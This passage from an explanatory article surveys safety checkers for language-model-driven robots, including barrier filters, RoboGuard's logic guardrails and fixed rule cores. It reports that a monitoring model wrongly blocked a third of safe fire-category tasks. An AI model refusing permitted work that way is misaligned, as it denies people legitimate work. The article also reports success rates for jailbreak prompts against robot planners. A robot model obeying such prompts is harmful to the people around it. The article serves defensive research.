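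The law requires drivers to wait because a child may step out from a place they cannot see. Suppose the example vehicle passes a bus at 5 m/s. The lane ahead is clear, so a checker that tests only the distance to detected obstacles accepts the manoeuvre. If a child then steps out 2 m ahead, the vehicle hits the child at 2.2 m/s even if it brakes at once, because it needs 2.5 m to stop.

Adding the rule "wait while the bus's red lights are flashing" would prevent this, but the checker would have to recognise the bus and its lights. A geometric lidar detector can measure the size of the bus but cannot detect whether its lights are flashing. Enforcing the rule therefore requires more perception than avoiding a collision with the bus.

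### Robots that act on instructions

For a household robot, the number of possible rules is much larger. With 200 kinds of object and 12 spatial relations, such as "above" and "beside", there are 200 × 199 × 12 = 477,600 combinations to classify as safe or unsafe. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 660 hours. The finished list would still not distinguish a hot stove from a cold one, because it covers only kinds of object and their spatial relations.

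Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, so their designers cannot list every task in advance. In some, a large language model writes a plan from a set of available actions, such as "go to the kitchen", and conventional software carries it out. Others use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers build these networks by extending models already trained on images and text (*Your Model Already Knows*, 2026).

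Earlier training does not reliably stop a robot from carrying out a dangerous instruction. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that require almost the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The researchers trained four models only on the safe tasks, and as the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

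In tests on a real robot arm, with harmless substitutes for the hazards, a model called π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Completion rates can also make a clumsy robot look cautious. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but came close to completing 61%, sometimes failing only because it dropped the object.

### A barrier layer under the model

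Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a safety filter called AEGIS beneath an existing vision-language-action model, without retraining it. AEGIS works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds the named object in the image.
3. Depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid.
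4. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. The distance h between the two ellipsoids serves as the barrier function.
5. At every step, the filter chooses the command closest to the model's proposal that satisfies h′ ≥ −10h. When the gap is 1 cm, for example, it may shrink by at most 10 cm/s.

The researchers tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs across 32 scenarios, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. In one set of tests, the model controlled only the gripper's position, and in another it also controlled the gripper's rotation.

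| Commands | Measure | Model alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Runs without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Position only | Tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | Runs without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Position and rotation | Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |

AEGIS often helped the robot finish its task by preventing collisions, because an object the robot knocks over may block its view of the target. But on long tasks with rotation, it lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, and the model may behave erratically in those positions.

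With rotation, the robot still collided in about 31% of runs. A theorem guarantees that the gripper avoids the obstacle, but only if AEGIS has identified the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Either condition can fail, and discarding the outer points can leave part of the obstacle outside the ellipsoid. The filter protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. The real-robot tests covered two tasks, and the paper gives no success rates for them.

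*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier condition into how the model generates movements. On the same benchmark, the robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of runs and completed 81.62% of tasks.

Neither result helps with the solvent. AEGIS might identify the stove as an obstacle and keep the gripper from touching it, but it would still let the arm put the solvent bottle down 5 cm from the stove.

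Barrier functions can also keep a robot out of spaces where there is nothing to hit. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a language model which spatial relations were unsafe for the object in the robot's hand. If the model classed holding a cup of water above a laptop as unsafe, the software extended the laptop's shape upwards and kept the gripper out of that space. In a kitchen test, the filter prevented a robot from putting a pressurised spray can on a stove.

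In one test with a cup of water, the arm violated some constraint 70% of the time with no filter, 65% with a filter for collisions alone, and 0% with the semantic filter. The researchers counted violations against the same constraints that the language model had written, so they would not have counted a violation of any constraint the model had left out.

### Turning general rules into constraints

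*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which is for robots that follow written plans. Its designers first give it a few general rules and a description of the robot's available actions. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.

During operation, RoboGuard receives a map of the places and objects the robot has found. A language model applies each rule to the map, reasoning step by step, and writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. If region 2 is a construction area, a constraint might be "always not goto(region 2)". This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot directly persuade it to drop a rule. The complete specification requires every constraint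 to hold:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

A conventional program turns the specification into a state machine and feeds it the proposed plan one action at a time. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the constraints. A plan to go to region 1 and then region 2 would fail at the second action.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment. Some tests used prompts designed to get around the planner's own safeguards.

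| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful plans carried out after a direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful plans carried out under the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful plans carried out when the attacker had full access to RoboGuard | – | 5.2% |

In the office environments, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when RoboGuard used step-by-step reasoning, compared with 12.8% when it didn't. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests prepared with the strongest attack, though this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The evidence that RoboGuard doesn't interfere with useful behaviour is weaker, because the researchers used only ten safe tasks.

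RoboGuard and AEGIS work at different speeds, and a robot could use both kinds of layer. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes an architecture where language and vision models update formal constraints about once a second, while a much faster loop enforces physical limits. Between updates, an arm moving at 0.2 m/s travels 20 cm under constraints that may be based on an earlier scene. If someone switches on the stove during that second, the rule about the solvent may come too late.

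### A learned component inside the checker

These designs can enforce rules that nobody wrote for a particular scene, but they put a learned component back inside the checker. A learned model decides which object the barrier function protects in AEGIS, and one writes the specification, φ_safe, in RoboGuard. The proof for RoboGuard's control program shows that the final plan satisfies φ_safe, but not that φ_safe prevents the harm. RoboGuard's failures in simulation occurred because the language model wrote unsuitable constraints, for example when it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

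RoboGuard's planner and its rule-writing model both used GPT-4o, so they could make the same mistake. If GPT-4o does not identify a certain solvent as flammable, the planner may have the robot put the solvent beside the stove, and RoboGuard may write no constraint against it. RoboGuard also cannot write constraints about a person or stove that is missing from the map because the robot hasn't found it yet.

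Chen and colleagues measured such gaps by placing a vision-language model above the robot's controller as a judge. The model's average detection rate was 77%, but it detected no hazards to property and only 73% of chemical hazards. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the tests, but wrongly blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

Retraining the robot's controller with added examples of the robot declining dangerous tasks was more effective in these tests. The real arm then completed 0.4% of the dangerous tasks, down from 39.6%, and still completed 47.4% of the safe ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. Retraining makes the controller less likely to need a checker, but it does not give the checker reliable rules.

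#### Checking the generated rules

In their agenda for assurance with foundation models, Zheng and colleagues propose using the models as assistants whose output other tools check. Before a system uses a generated specification, engineers should test whether it is grammatically correct, uses the right data types, can be satisfied, traces back to a system requirement and agrees with the system's observed behaviour.

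For the solvent, such checks could reject a constraint that names a shelf missing from the map or one that requires the bottle to be in two places at once. They would accept an empty list of constraints, because it contains no contradictions. It would help more to start from the general rules and require each one to produce either a constraint or a stated reason why none is needed. A missing fire rule would then at least be visible.

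Zheng and colleagues also want perception components to report "unknown" when they cannot identify something reliably. The checker could then treat an unidentified liquid as flammable. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not measure how many bad rules such checks would catch. The best evidence for formal checking is RoboGuard's proof, which covers whether a specification is enforced but not what the specification contains.

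#### Asking a person

Grosvenor and colleagues built GURU, an automation system for engineering and operations. People set its goals and constraints, approve consequential actions and can override it. Its headline results concern simulations, predictions and automated checks, so they are not evidence of how often a person would catch a bad rule.

On a test set of more than 50 known constraints, Brunke and colleagues' best method found 99% of those needed, but only 60% of the constraints it wrote were correct. At those rates, it would write about 165 constraints for every 100 needed, and 66 of them would be unnecessary. A reviewer can delete those 66 but would find it harder to notice the missing one, because it is not on the list. The researchers had adjusted their prompt until it performed well on this test set, so the method may miss more in a new kitchen.

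People are more useful when they review a few general rules in advance than when they approve every movement. The operator in Tempe showed how unreliable a person can be at continuous monitoring. Human input also needs checking, which is why the flight-test team added the check on new airspace boundaries.

#### Keeping a fixed core

A system can also have a small set of rules that no learned model may change. In GURU, a program checks each consequential action against hard limits and blocks any that would break one, whatever its expected benefit. The separation and airspace rules in the planned flight test could serve the same purpose. Proofs and experiments with conventional filters support this approach when sensors can measure the quantities in the rules. RoboGuard's three rules are also fixed, but a learned model interprets them.

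For the solvent, a fixed rule could use a temperature sensor to stop the arm from putting anything down within 30 cm of a surface hotter than 50 °C. This works even if no model recognises the bottle or classifies its contents as flammable. But it also stops the robot from putting a pan on a hot stove.

Engineers could allow exceptions for a short list of approved cookware. The robot would then keep any object it doesn't recognise away from the stove, which is safer than using a list of forbidden objects that might omit the solvent. The robot could still mistake the bottle for a pan. Weighing the object or reading a tag on each pan would give the checker a second source of evidence, but the robot could then cook only with registered equipment.
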